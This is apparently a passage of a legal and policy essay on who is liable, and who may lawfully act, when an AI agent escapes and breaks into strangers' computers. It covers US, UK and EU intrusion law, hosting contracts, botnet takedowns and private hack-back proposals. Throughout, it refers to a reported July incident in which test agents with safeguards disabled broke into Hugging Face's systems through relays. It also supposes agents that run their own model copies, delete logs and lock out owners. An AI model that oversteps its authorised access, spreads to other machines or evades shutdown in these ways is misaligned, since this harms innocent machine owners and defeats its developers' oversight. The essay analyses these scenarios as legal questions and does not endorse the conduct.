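The developer may also be responsible for the break-in it is trying to end. That depends first on whom the law treats as having accessed the machine. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case so far, although it concerned an AI shopping assistant.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent. When a user tells the agent to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, relying on the 2016 *Power Ventures* decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this decision allows a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their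 passwords with it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Smith wrote for the court that "whoever" in the statute refers to a person, so the agent itself could not be the one accessing Amazon. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon through the agent, because the browser on the user's computer communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. Sending the agent instructions was not enough by itself to make Perplexity the one accessing Amazon. The court left open whether a developer could, on other facts, control an agent so closely that the access would be the developer's. Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court on 18 August, according to Yona (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, though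 the underlying lawsuit can continue.

For a runaway agent, the useful part of the ruling is that an agent cannot itself commit the offence. The part about the user applies less well, because no user with an account is visiting the hijacked machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the result may differ when an agent communicates directly with a third party's servers. OpenAI's agents in July were much closer to that situation. They worked from OpenAI's own test environment, through some outside relays and with no customer directing them, so a court could quite easily find that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's machines.

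If the model itself runs on a hijacked machine, its next break-in starts from a stranger's computer and may involve no contact with the developer. Under a test based on which computers communicate, the developer has then accessed nothing, and the stranger plainly did not intend to access anything. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that such a test is not durable, since providers increasingly run agents on their own servers. Wu would ask for whom the agent was acting. An agent doing what its user asked would presumptively have the user's authorization, unless the provider was using the access for its own purposes. Wu's test works better for a runaway agent, because a user who has no right to enter a stranger's machine cannot authorize an agent to enter it. The test would identify someone whose access could be examined, but that person's intent would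 still need proof.

### Whether the agent's own entry is a crime

Intent is the harder problem. According to a court report on Stockopedia, a judge at the Amazon appeal hearing asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If it does not, or if its intent does not count, a prosecutor has to show that a human or a company had the intent.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. A person who tells an agent to hack is guilty under the ordinary rules. If someone gives a capable agent a vague goal, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable and whether the person was wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided confirming what they suspected. If neither the developer nor the operator anticipated the intrusion, criminal intent is hard to prove, although ignored warnings and disabled safeguards would count against them.

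The July attack had both of those features, since OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and let the tests resume after earlier alerts. But its staff investigated those alerts and misjudged them, which on the public evidence looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

Cohen and colleagues see a plausible case under (a)(5)(B), on the theory that running such a model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet was reckless. But recklessness in that offence relates only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal over the Morris worm, but Robert Morris meant the worm to enter other people's computers, and the dispute was about whether he also had to intend the harm. OpenAI's agents had instructions to attack targets inside a test. A court would have to interpret the intention to run that test broadly enough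 to cover access to Hugging Face's systems, and the rule that courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour makes this harder.

Former prosecutors disagree about whether a company could be prosecuted for what its agent does. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, who thinks an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, says the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. An executive order from June directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled intrusions, but it does not change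 what they must prove.

So an agent's accidental break-in may well not be a federal crime. This affects efforts to stop the agent as well as to punish anyone, because a civil claim under the CFAA requires a violation, and some of the warrants for acting on hijacked machines rely on a suspected offence under (a)(5). Investigators can often begin without knowing who is responsible, as they would have had to in the week before OpenAI identified its agents. If a developer then comes forward and shows that the break-in was an accident, investigators get the information they most need, but the developer's evidence may weaken their legal basis for acting on it.

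The gap is smallest where a person stole the model or told the agent to break in, because that person's intent is enough. It is also small when the developer still serves the model, because a developer that learned of the intrusion and kept answering the agent's requests would find it much harder to call the next break-in unintended. If the agent runs its own copy of the model, the developer does nothing further after learning of the intrusion, so there may be no later act to prosecute. The legal basis for government action could therefore be weakest for the agents that are hardest to stop by other means.

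Civil claims may fill part of this gap by helping an owner recover money, but they do not supply the missing federal offence. Alston & Bird describes a recent California statute that generally prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Smith's opinion also left tort claims open.

### The UK and Europe

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways stricter than the CFAA. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the person obtains no information. Section 3 covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer if the person knows it is unauthorised and either intends to impair a program's operation or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence under section 3 is ten years in prison. Because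 section 3 does not require access, sending a stop message could be an offence unless the owner's implied consent covers it. Logging in to end the process is an offence under section 1 and probably section 3. Refusing to serve the model is lawful, as in the US.

Good motives have not protected people in Britain either. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had probed a tsunami charity's website because he suspected it was fraudulent. Researchers have campaigned for a statutory defence, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Such a defence would help someone who discovers how the agent got in, but it would not obviously cover ending the agent's process and would be even less likely to cover deleting its files.

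In the EU, Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right", at least where the person infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. Conduct is "without right" if neither the system's owner nor another right holder authorises it and national law does not permit it. This minimum leaves a rescuer slightly more room than the CFAA does. Someone who enters through a back door left by the agent may not have infringed a security measure. The directive's interference offence requires serious hindrance of the owner's system, which ending an unwanted process does not cause. Deleting the agent's files is closer to the separate offence of deleting data. But member states may go further than the minimum, and many criminal codes have no explicit rule on unwanted programs.

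Reading the agent's traffic is risky in Europe too. The directive covers intentionally intercepting non-public transmissions without right. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes interception without lawful authority an offence.

The directive's offences, like the British ones, also require intention, so European prosecutors would face much the same difficulty over an agent's accidental break-in.

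The phrase "without right" also appears in the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on cybercrime. According to the treaty's official explanatory report, conduct may be lawful because of consent, self-defence, necessity or other principles in national law. The treaty therefore allows a country to excuse a rescuer but does not require it to. Germany has a general necessity rule in section 34 of its Criminal Code. It justifies an otherwise criminal act if the person cannot avert a present danger in any other way and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. A developer that entered a German company's server to stop an agent from damaging medical equipment would have a serious argument under that section if neither the company nor its host could have acted in time.

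## What owners, hosting companies and the developer may do without a court

The owner of a hijacked machine, the companies that host and connect it, and the agent's developer can all act without a judge's permission. Intrusion law doesn't prevent the owner from acting on the machine or letting someone else do so. The companies can usually withdraw their services under existing contracts, and the developer can stop serving the model. When enough of them cooperate, they can disrupt a large operation within a day or so, as the disconnections of two spam botnets in 2008 and 2009 showed. The spam returned after about four months in one case and in under three weeks in the other.

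### The owner's powers and the owner's consent

An owner can disconnect its machine, read whatever the agent left there and wipe it, but wiping it first may destroy the only record of which passwords the agent stole and which other machines it was using. Unplugging the network cable is safer, although an agent whose model runs on the same machine will keep running and can go on deleting logs. Switching the machine off stops the agent but loses whatever was in memory, possibly including its latest exchanges with the model. The owner of a virtual machine can often pause it and save its memory and disk, which stops the agent and keeps the evidence. On a physical machine, investigators usually disconnect it, copy the memory and the disk, and only then wipe it.

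Many owners will want help removing the agent, and the developer is the obvious helper because it knows the agent best. But the developer also has the most to gain from a thorough wipe, since the files may show that it was at fault. An owner should therefore keep its own copy of the files before letting the developer delete anything. An owner that expects a lawsuit may have to do so, because US courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records.

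The CFAA does not require consent to take a particular form, so a telephone call can be enough. The scope of the consent matters more, because a helper who logs in lawfully but then exceeds that scope by deleting files risks committing the intentional damage offence. A careful written consent would name the machines, the people who may enter them and the date when permission ends. It would list the permitted acts separately, because copying a disk, ending a process and resetting passwords carry different risks, and it would cover private data belonging to employees or customers. The owner also needs to know what it is agreeing to. If a developer offered a "routine update" without mentioning the break-in, a court could well disregard the consent.

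It is less clear who can consent when several parties share a machine or one rents it from another. American courts have faced a similar question about police searches. The Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house, but in *United States v. Matlock* (1974) it accepted consent from a person with common authority over the place searched. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a shared computer and held that one user could not consent to a search of another's password-protected files. These rulings concern constitutional limits on the police, not authorization under the CFAA, but they are a reasonable guide.

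On this reasoning, a cloud host is like a landlord, in that it can cut off a customer's machine but cannot let the developer into it. The customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, is consistent with this. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law, and not to disclose it to third parties unless the law or a binding government order requires it.

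| What the agent hijacked | Who can probably consent | What that consent leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own computer | Someone with authority over the company's systems | Employees' personal accounts on other services |
| A rented virtual machine | The customer who rents it | The host's hardware and other customers' machines |
| A computer with several users | Whoever administers it, for the system as a whole | Perhaps the users' separately protected files |
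| A household device | The householder | The manufacturer's servers |
| An account on an online service | The account holder, unless the service objects | Other users' data |

### What the 2015 Act permits

In the US, written consent has a stronger effect under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its central section, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code, applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Under it, a private company may monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and another organisation's systems with that organisation's authorization and written consent. The Wiretap Act's exception for intruders requires a government investigation, but a developer with the owner's authorization and written consent could use this section to read the agent's traffic on a hijacked machine without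 waiting for one.

The Act also allows a company to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems to protect its own rights or property. The company may operate one on somebody else's system only with written consent for that particular measure, and only to protect the consenting party. A general contract for security services may therefore not be enough.

A defensive measure is any action, device or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. Blocking the agent's traffic at the edge of a company's own network qualifies. The definition excludes any measure that destroys, makes unusable, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to a system or data belonging to someone who has not consented.

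Congress added the words about access while considering the bill. In its report on an earlier version, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2015) recognised an "inherent right of self-defense" for companies' own networks. It considered entering other people's systems or running code on them "offensive", but the definition it described excluded only destructive or substantially harmful measures. By the debate of 27 October, the bill's managers had clarified that defensive measures did not include gaining unauthorized access to another's network (Congressional Record, 2015). Under the earlier wording, someone trying to stop an agent could have argued that logging in to a stranger's machine and quietly ending the agent's process was permitted because it harmed nobody, but the enacted text rules that argument out. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal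 Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, 2024) confirms that a measure enabling unauthorized access falls outside the definition even if it does no substantial harm.

The Senate committee knew that a measure on one network could affect others, and it intended to allow such side effects unless they caused substantial harm. A company that blocks traffic from a hijacked machine can therefore rely on the Act even if the block also interrupts some of the owner's legitimate traffic.

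The Act probably doesn't settle whether stop messages are lawful. A developer could describe such a message as a measure on its own server, where the agent collects it. But the message takes effect on the stranger's machine, and the two departments' guidance rules out executing code on another organisation's systems. The Act doesn't forbid stop messages either, since it doesn't restrict otherwise lawful activity.

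The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat suits runaway agents better than the CFAA does, because it does not mention intent. It covers an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system's security. An accidental break-in by an agent may not be a federal crime, but it should still count as a threat that an owner can monitor and defend against.

The Act's protection from lawsuits is narrower than its permission. Its section *Protection from liability* bars claims over monitoring and information sharing but does not mention operating defensive measures. The Senate committee's report makes clear that the omission was deliberate. A helper who has the owner's consent but deletes the wrong file may therefore still be sued for negligence or breach of contract, and would be wise to agree with the owner beforehand on who bears that risk.

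The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it is due to expire on 11 December under a stopgap funding measure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. It originally expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the extension signed on 3 February 2026, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it to obtain an amendment on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

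If the Act lapses again, owners can still clean their own machines and authorise others to help. A helper would lose the Act's protection from lawsuits over new monitoring and would have to rely on the Wiretap Act's narrower exceptions. Those exceptions may be enough in most cases, but a lawyer would need time to check, and an agent could spread in the meantime.

### Hosts, internet providers and registrars

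Cloud contracts give hosts broad powers to suspend customers. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice", with no warning period, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". AWS can therefore act to protect a stranger whom an agent is attacking from an AWS machine. It may also suspend a customer for possible fraud, which would cover an account that an agent opened with stolen money.

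Google Cloud's terms are slightly more gradual. For an ordinary breach of its acceptable use rules, Google may suspend the service if the customer has not fixed the problem within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a summary of the contract. In four urgent situations, according to the same summary, Google may suspend the service as soon as it gives notice. One of these is suspected access by an unauthorised third party, an almost exact description of a hijacked account.

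A host that suspends the wrong customer risks little under its contract. AWS excludes liability for its services being unavailable and limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. The customer can also owe fees for the suspension period. A hospital or payroll company could lose far more from a day offline than it pays in a year of cloud fees, and the people who depend on either have no contract with the host.

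A hosting company that mistook a customer's own AI agents for a runaway one could take widely used services offline. In May 2024, a configuration error at Google Cloud, unrelated to security, deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members lost access to their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it kept backups with another provider. A host that knows which virtual machine the agent is using could do less damage by suspending only that machine instead of the whole account.

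Suspension also preserves more evidence than termination. When an AWS contract ends in the ordinary way, AWS promises not to remove the customer's content for 30 days, but it makes no such promise if it terminates the contract because of a security risk. Anyone asking a host to act should therefore ask for a suspension and, if possible, a saved copy of the machine.

Internet providers and domain registrars have less precise tools. An internet provider can usually disconnect a subscriber who breaks its rules, but this cuts off everyone in the household or office. EU open internet rules generally forbid providers from blocking traffic, except when necessary to protect the security of the network or of users' equipment.

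A registrar can suspend a domain name or redirect it to a sinkhole. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, have required registrars to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that a domain serves a botnet or spreads malware. The requirement covers endings such as .com, while country endings have their own rules. Suspending or redirecting domains would have been little use against the July agents, because no registrar could sensibly suspend a public dataset platform or a popular paste site to block a few messages.

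### The developer's own controls

A developer can revoke the key a program uses to identify itself to the model, cancel the customer's account or stop serving the model. Developers' standard terms generally allow suspension for misuse. To revoke a key or cancel an account, the developer must be able to recognise the agent among all its customers. If the key was stolen from a genuine customer, revoking it is less disruptive than suspending the account, because the customer can resume work within minutes using a new key.

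Taking the whole model offline works even if the developer cannot tell which requests come from the agent, but it cuts off every user. Anthropic did this in June 2026, as Perez recounts, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public one did not return worldwide until 1 July. So a developer can withdraw a hosted model at short notice, but it would hesitate to do so over one agent of uncertain identity. The choice is easier for a model without customers, such as the research model that OpenAI withdrew in July.

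Some developers also sell their models through other companies' clouds, where the cloud company may control the access keys and run the servers. In that case, the developer has to ask the cloud company to cut the agent off, which could take longer than revoking a key directly.

It is dangerous for a developer to keep answering the agent's requests in order to trace the hijacked machines, because each answer could help the agent break into another machine. The developer can often collect the machines' addresses while refusing every request, since many programs retry after a refusal and each retry reveals the address it comes from. An agent that sends its calls through relays, as the July agents did with some of their traffic, would reveal only the relays' addresses.

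### Two tests: McColo and Mega-D

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included operators of several of the world's largest spam botnets. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, sent evidence collected by security researchers to the two main companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both disconnected it on 11 November without a court order. One, Hurricane Electric, did so within an hour of examining the evidence. Worldwide spam immediately fell by between half and three-quarters, on most estimates. The estimates came from email-filtering companies that each saw only their own customers' mail, but the drop was too large for that to explain it.

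The hijacked computers still carried the botnets' software, and the botnets' operators began looking for ways to reconnect to them. On Saturday 15 November, McColo briefly came back online through another carrier, TeliaSonera. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used those hours to move its control to servers in Russia. Machines in another botnet, Srizbi, tried a changing series of domain names when they lost their command server. The security company FireEye worked out the series and registered the names first, but stopped after about two weeks because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered the next names and regained control of many machines. By the second half of March 2009, Google measured spam back at its earlier level.

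In November 2009, FireEye tried to close more of these routes when it acted against Mega-D, a botnet of about 250,000 machines. It asked hosts to disconnect the command servers, persuaded registrars to disable the domain names in use and registered the spare names it had found in the bots' code. The American hosts cooperated, but those in Turkey and Israel did not. MessageLabs, an email security company, attributed 11.8% of all spam to Mega-D on 1 November and less than 0.1% three days later.

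Mega-D recovered faster than spam had after the McColo disconnection, even though this disconnection was better prepared. By 22 November Mega-D was sending more spam than before, and M86 Security, another email security company, put its share of the world total at about 17% by 13 December. The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, but both show that the disconnection had little lasting effect. The operators were still free and could rebuild.

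If the developer cut off an agent that relied on its model, the agent could recover the way Mega-D did only if it switched to another company's model. If the agent carried its own model, hosts would have to isolate all the machines running copies of it almost simultaneously, and neither botnet action attempted anything comparable. Hosts would need to act together because the agent might need only minutes of restored connection to do what took Rustock's operators a few hours.

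### When nobody with authority acts

People trying to stop an agent often have only an IP address. The provider behind that address usually knows which customer was using it, but privacy law or its own policy may stop it from revealing the name. It can still forward a warning. Google researchers who studied about 760,000 website hijackings in 2014 and 2015 found that contacting a site's operator directly made a clean-up over 50% more likely, though many sites remained compromised. The owners of smart ovens and forgotten test servers are probably harder to reach than people who run websites. A message from an unknown AI company asking for permission to log in would also look like fraud.

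Hosts may refuse to help because they profit from bad customers, as McColo apparently did, or because they receive many complaints and cannot tell which are true. The 2015 Act expressly creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on a threat report, and no liability for declining to take part. If a host refuses, a private company can ask a court to compel it, or can approach the companies that connect the host to the internet. The second approach worked against McColo because it was small and depended heavily on two suppliers, but no internet carrier would disconnect AWS to stop one agent.

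## The dispute over private hack-back

Hack-back means entering or disrupting another party's computer, without authorization, in response to an attack. It becomes tempting when an agent is running on a stranger's machine and neither the machine's owner nor its host will act. US law forbids private companies to do it, and lawyers and politicians have argued for well over a decade about relaxing the ban. The main proposals would relax it for either victims of an attack or companies working for the government. None would clearly let a developer enter an innocent owner's machine to stop its own agent.

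### From watching to disabling

A company may watch its own network and set traps there. One common trap is a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders so defenders can record what they do. Another is a canary token, a hidden marker in a file that reports when somebody opens it. If the intruder copies the file and opens it elsewhere, the token sends back information from a machine the company doesn't control. Raghavan and colleagues think this could violate the CFAA, and that scanning other people's networks carries a similar risk. They treat disabling an attacker's machine as off limits without government authorization.

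A decoy password is probably safer than a token because it runs no code on anyone else's machine. If an agent steals the password and tries it, the attempt reaches the company's own server, along with the address it came from. That address may belong to another hijacked machine, and the company can then try to warn its owner.

The last column of the table gives the position under a bill from 2017, the best-known attempt to change these rules.

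| Measure | Where it takes effect | US law now | Under the 2017 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching traffic, running a honeypot | Own network | Lawful | No change |
| Beacon in a file the intruder copies | Intruder's machine | May be an offence | Lawful if it does no serious harm and opens no back door |
| Scanning a third party's machine used in the attack | Third party's machine | May be an offence | Defence, as far as attribution requires |
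| Entering the attacker's own computer | Attacker's machine | Offence | Defence, after notice to the FBI |
| Entering a third party's hijacked machine | Third party's machine | Offence | Still an offence |
| Destroying other people's data | Any machine but one's own | Offence | Still an offence |

### The bills of 2017 and 2019

In 2017, Representatives Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democrat, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would have given the victim of a persistent unauthorized intrusion, and anyone acting at the victim's direction, a defence against prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The victim could have entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack on the victim's own network, or study the attacker's methods.

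Before acting, the defender would have had to tell an FBI-led task force what it planned to target and how it would preserve evidence and protect other people's machines. It would then have had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, which would only have confirmed that the notice had arrived. Defenders could also have asked for a review of their plans under a two-year pilot scheme. Americans whose computers a defender targeted could still have sued, and the legal defence would have expired after two years.

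The bill gave separate protection to an "intermediary computer", meaning a machine that the attacker used to launch or hide the attack but did not own or have under its "primary control". A defender could examine such a machine from outside but not enter it. Most hijacked machines would presumably qualify. But an agent that has taken administrator control and locked out the owner arguably has primary control of the machine, so the owner could lose this protection. A court might well reject that reading, but nothing in the bill rules it out.

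The bill would have produced odd results if applied to the July attack. Hugging Face was the defender, and the attacker would presumably have been OpenAI, because the bill required an attacker to be "a person or an entity", which an agent is not. After notifying the FBI, Hugging Face would have had a defence for breaking into OpenAI's test environment to stop the attack, if it had known the attack came from there. It would have had no defence for remotely entering the Modal customer's container if doing so required permission. OpenAI was not the victim of the attack on Hugging Face, so the bill would have given it no right to pursue its own agents unless Hugging Face had directed it to. Even then, OpenAI could not have entered the container.

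The bill's opening findings called for "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution", but its operative text set no standard for skill or confidence. Graves and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, tried again with nearly identical terms in the U.S. Congress' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019). That version died in committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*.

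### Letters of marque

Letters of marque were government licences that allowed private ships to attack and capture a country's enemies. The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant them. In August 2025 David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, a bill that would use them against cybercriminals. In *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), his office described the idea as deputizing licensed cyber operators.

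The bill would let licence holders seize people and property outside US territory if the president determined that the people were members of a criminal enterprise, or conspirators, involved in cybercrime, according to a summary by the website Policy Soup, *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. Each licence holder would first have to post a security bond, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, Uren (2025) favoured private hacking in some circumstances but expected the bill to fail in its current form.

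Such a licence would rarely help with a runaway agent, because an agent that escapes by accident is not part of a criminal enterprise, and neither are the owners of the machines it hijacks. The bill might cover a foreign gang that had stolen a model, but seizing the gang's property would not remove the agent from someone else's server.

### What changed in 2026

In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, Lawfare reported. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, according to CyberScoop. Five months later, the president authorised companies to do something close to that, though under federal control.

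The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026) sets up a scheme under which vetted US companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. The companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require a bond of at least $1 million. Two directors, one from each department, must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

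The memorandum appeared a month after the attack on Hugging Face, but its public text does not mention AI, and its limits exclude most runaway agents. The target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against American interests. A company that finds it has exceeded what the directors approved, for example by accidentally targeting a computer in the US or under an American's control, must stop and report it. The scheme could therefore apply if a foreign gang ran a stolen model on machines abroad, but not if an American developer lost control of its own agent. The duty to stop could also protect an innocent foreign owner whose machine was outside the approved operation, although the memorandum does not mention such owners.

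A developer could still contribute information, because participating companies may make commercial agreements to receive threat data from other businesses and use it to propose operations. If a gang were using a developer's model, the developer could give its records of the gang's calls to the model to an approved company, which would do the hacking.

The legal basis is the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that no court has squarely decided whether that exemption protects a private company working for the government. They add that the memorandum does not address state computer crime laws, foreign law, lawsuits by third parties or who would pay damages. A contractor that follows government orders may have immunity from some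 claims under state law, but Cooper and Chertoff read a recent Supreme Court decision as denying immunity for conduct the government did not order or authorise.

An essay from Aspen Digital argues that the scheme is effectively privateering, because a bond is needed only when the operator is somewhat independent of the state. The administration regards the companies as ordinary contractors. The scheme's text better supports the administration's view, since privateers chose which ships to attack and these companies need written approval for each operation. But the companies may propose the targets, and directors who receive many proposals could come to approve them with little scrutiny.

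Cairncross defended the scheme at the end of September (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). In mid-October the government was still preparing to appoint the scheme's leaders and had not settled payment or legal protection for the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). Bailey doubts that executives of companies large enough to make a difference will accept such ill-defined risks (2026, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*).

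Some of those large companies already disrupt criminals by other means. Microsoft has a Digital Crimes Unit, and Google's new disruption unit acted this year against IPIDEA, a network that routed traffic through household internet connections. Both have relied on court orders, so their work does not widen what companies may do on their own. The law firm Buchalter (2026), writing about Google's unit in April, concluded that the CFAA still bars indiscriminate private hack-back.

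### The case for and the case against

Supporters of hack-back argue that there are too few police to deal with computer crime. The 2017 bill noted that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015, and the 2019 version gave 165 for 2017. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Graves called the status quo "unacceptable". The figures do show that few hackers are prosecuted, but breaking into their machines would not obviously lead to more prosecutions. Prosecutions are also the wrong measure for a runaway agent, because there may be nobody to prosecute. The number of investigators who can obtain a warrant at short notice, including at weekends, matters more. The shortage of government cyber defenders is also partly a policy choice. According to Lawfare, the administration obtained $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while cutting about $1.2 billion from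 civilian cyber defence.

A stronger argument for allowing private hack-back is that some companies have the skill to do it. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an email company that has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw it could use to send victims the keys to their files. The company's employees could go to prison for using the flaw. The company can tell the FBI what it knows, but the gang may fix the flaw before the FBI acts.

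The best argument for hack-back against agents is speed, since an agent can reach another machine in less time than it takes to find the right official. But the safeguards that make hack-back more acceptable also slow it down. The 2017 bill would have required defenders to wait for the FBI's acknowledgement, and the 2026 scheme requires companies to wait for written approval. Keeping up with a spreading agent would probably require letting companies act first and explain later, which none of these proposals allows.

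The main objection to hack-back is that a defender will hit the wrong machine. Attackers often work through other people's corporate servers, university networks and personal devices. Supporters reply that a careful defender can identify the attacker, and that a criminal has little right to complain when a victim strikes back. That reply fails for a runaway agent on hijacked machines, even if the identification is perfect, because the machines' owners have done nothing wrong.

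Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer who later became a judge, offered a better answer in the early 2000s. The common law sometimes lets a person enter a neighbour's land to end a nuisance, normally after asking the neighbour to deal with it. Karnow argued that a company under attack from an infected computer might have a similar right. The right does not depend on the owner being at fault, so it suits hijacked machines. But it developed as a defence to claims between neighbours and does not easily override a federal criminal statute, and having to ask the owner first would remove much of the gain in speed.

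Other opponents worry more about escalation. Ron Deibert, director of the Toronto research centre Citizen Lab, argues that private operations would weaken oversight and create counterintelligence risks, according to the centre's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026). The law firm Steptoe warns in *Private Sector Hackers* that retaliation could fall on participating companies and on others. There is some evidence for this. While the FBI was disrupting a botnet linked to the Chinese group Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic. They gave up only when they realised whom they were attacking, and a private company could not expect the same restraint.

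The government can reply that it now approves each operation and can check it against diplomatic and intelligence interests. That addresses part of the problem when the targets are foreign gangs. When an agent has escaped by accident, revenge is less likely than a mistake. A foreign government could see an American company inside a hospital's server and mistake the attempt to stop the agent for another attack. Even without such a mistake, the attempt may be a crime in the country where the machine is.

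### A developer chasing its own agent

A developer that pursues its own agent seems to avoid the usual problem of attribution. It knows how the agent works, which commands will stop it and which files it tends to leave behind. It may also have records of every call the agent made to its model.

Those records, however, exist only while the agent depends on the developer's servers, and in that case the developer can usually stop the agent from making decisions by refusing its calls to the model. If the agent carries its own model, entering the machines it runs on would be far more useful, but the developer has no calls to trace and may be no better than anyone else at finding those machines. So a right of pursuit would be most useful when the developer has the least advantage in using it. The developer may also want to remove what the agent left behind after cutting off the model, but that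 is less urgent, and there is usually time to contact the owner.

The developer might argue that it is only retrieving its own property. In a 2012 debate, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, suggested that a company whose data a hacker had stolen might have authority to follow the data onto the hacker's computer. Orin Kerr, a law professor, replied that authorization comes from the owner of the computer, not the owner of the data. Kerr's reading fits the CFAA better and is even more persuasive when the computer belongs to another victim.

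Older property law gives no broader right to hack back. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, recognises a privilege to enter someone's land to recover goods. But the privilege does not apply if the goods got there through the claimant's own wrongdoing or negligence, and anyone who uses it normally has to pay for any harm they cause. A developer that carelessly let an agent escape would therefore not have the privilege, even if a court were willing to treat a server like land.

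The developer also has an interest in removing evidence of its own mistakes. Even an honest developer could destroy that evidence by cleaning the machine thoroughly, and the owner might never learn of the intrusion. The 2017 bill required defenders to tell the FBI how they would preserve evidence of the attacker's crime, but a developer might be preserving evidence against itself. If legislators ever create an exception for developers, they would do better to permit only pausing the agent, after an independent party has copied the machine's memory and disk, and to require prompt notice to the owner. The exception would also need to cover the independent party, which would have to enter the machine to copy it.

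### Well-meant worms

People have released supposedly helpful code onto strangers' machines before. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, also called Nachi, began infecting computers through that flaw and one other. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster used, and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

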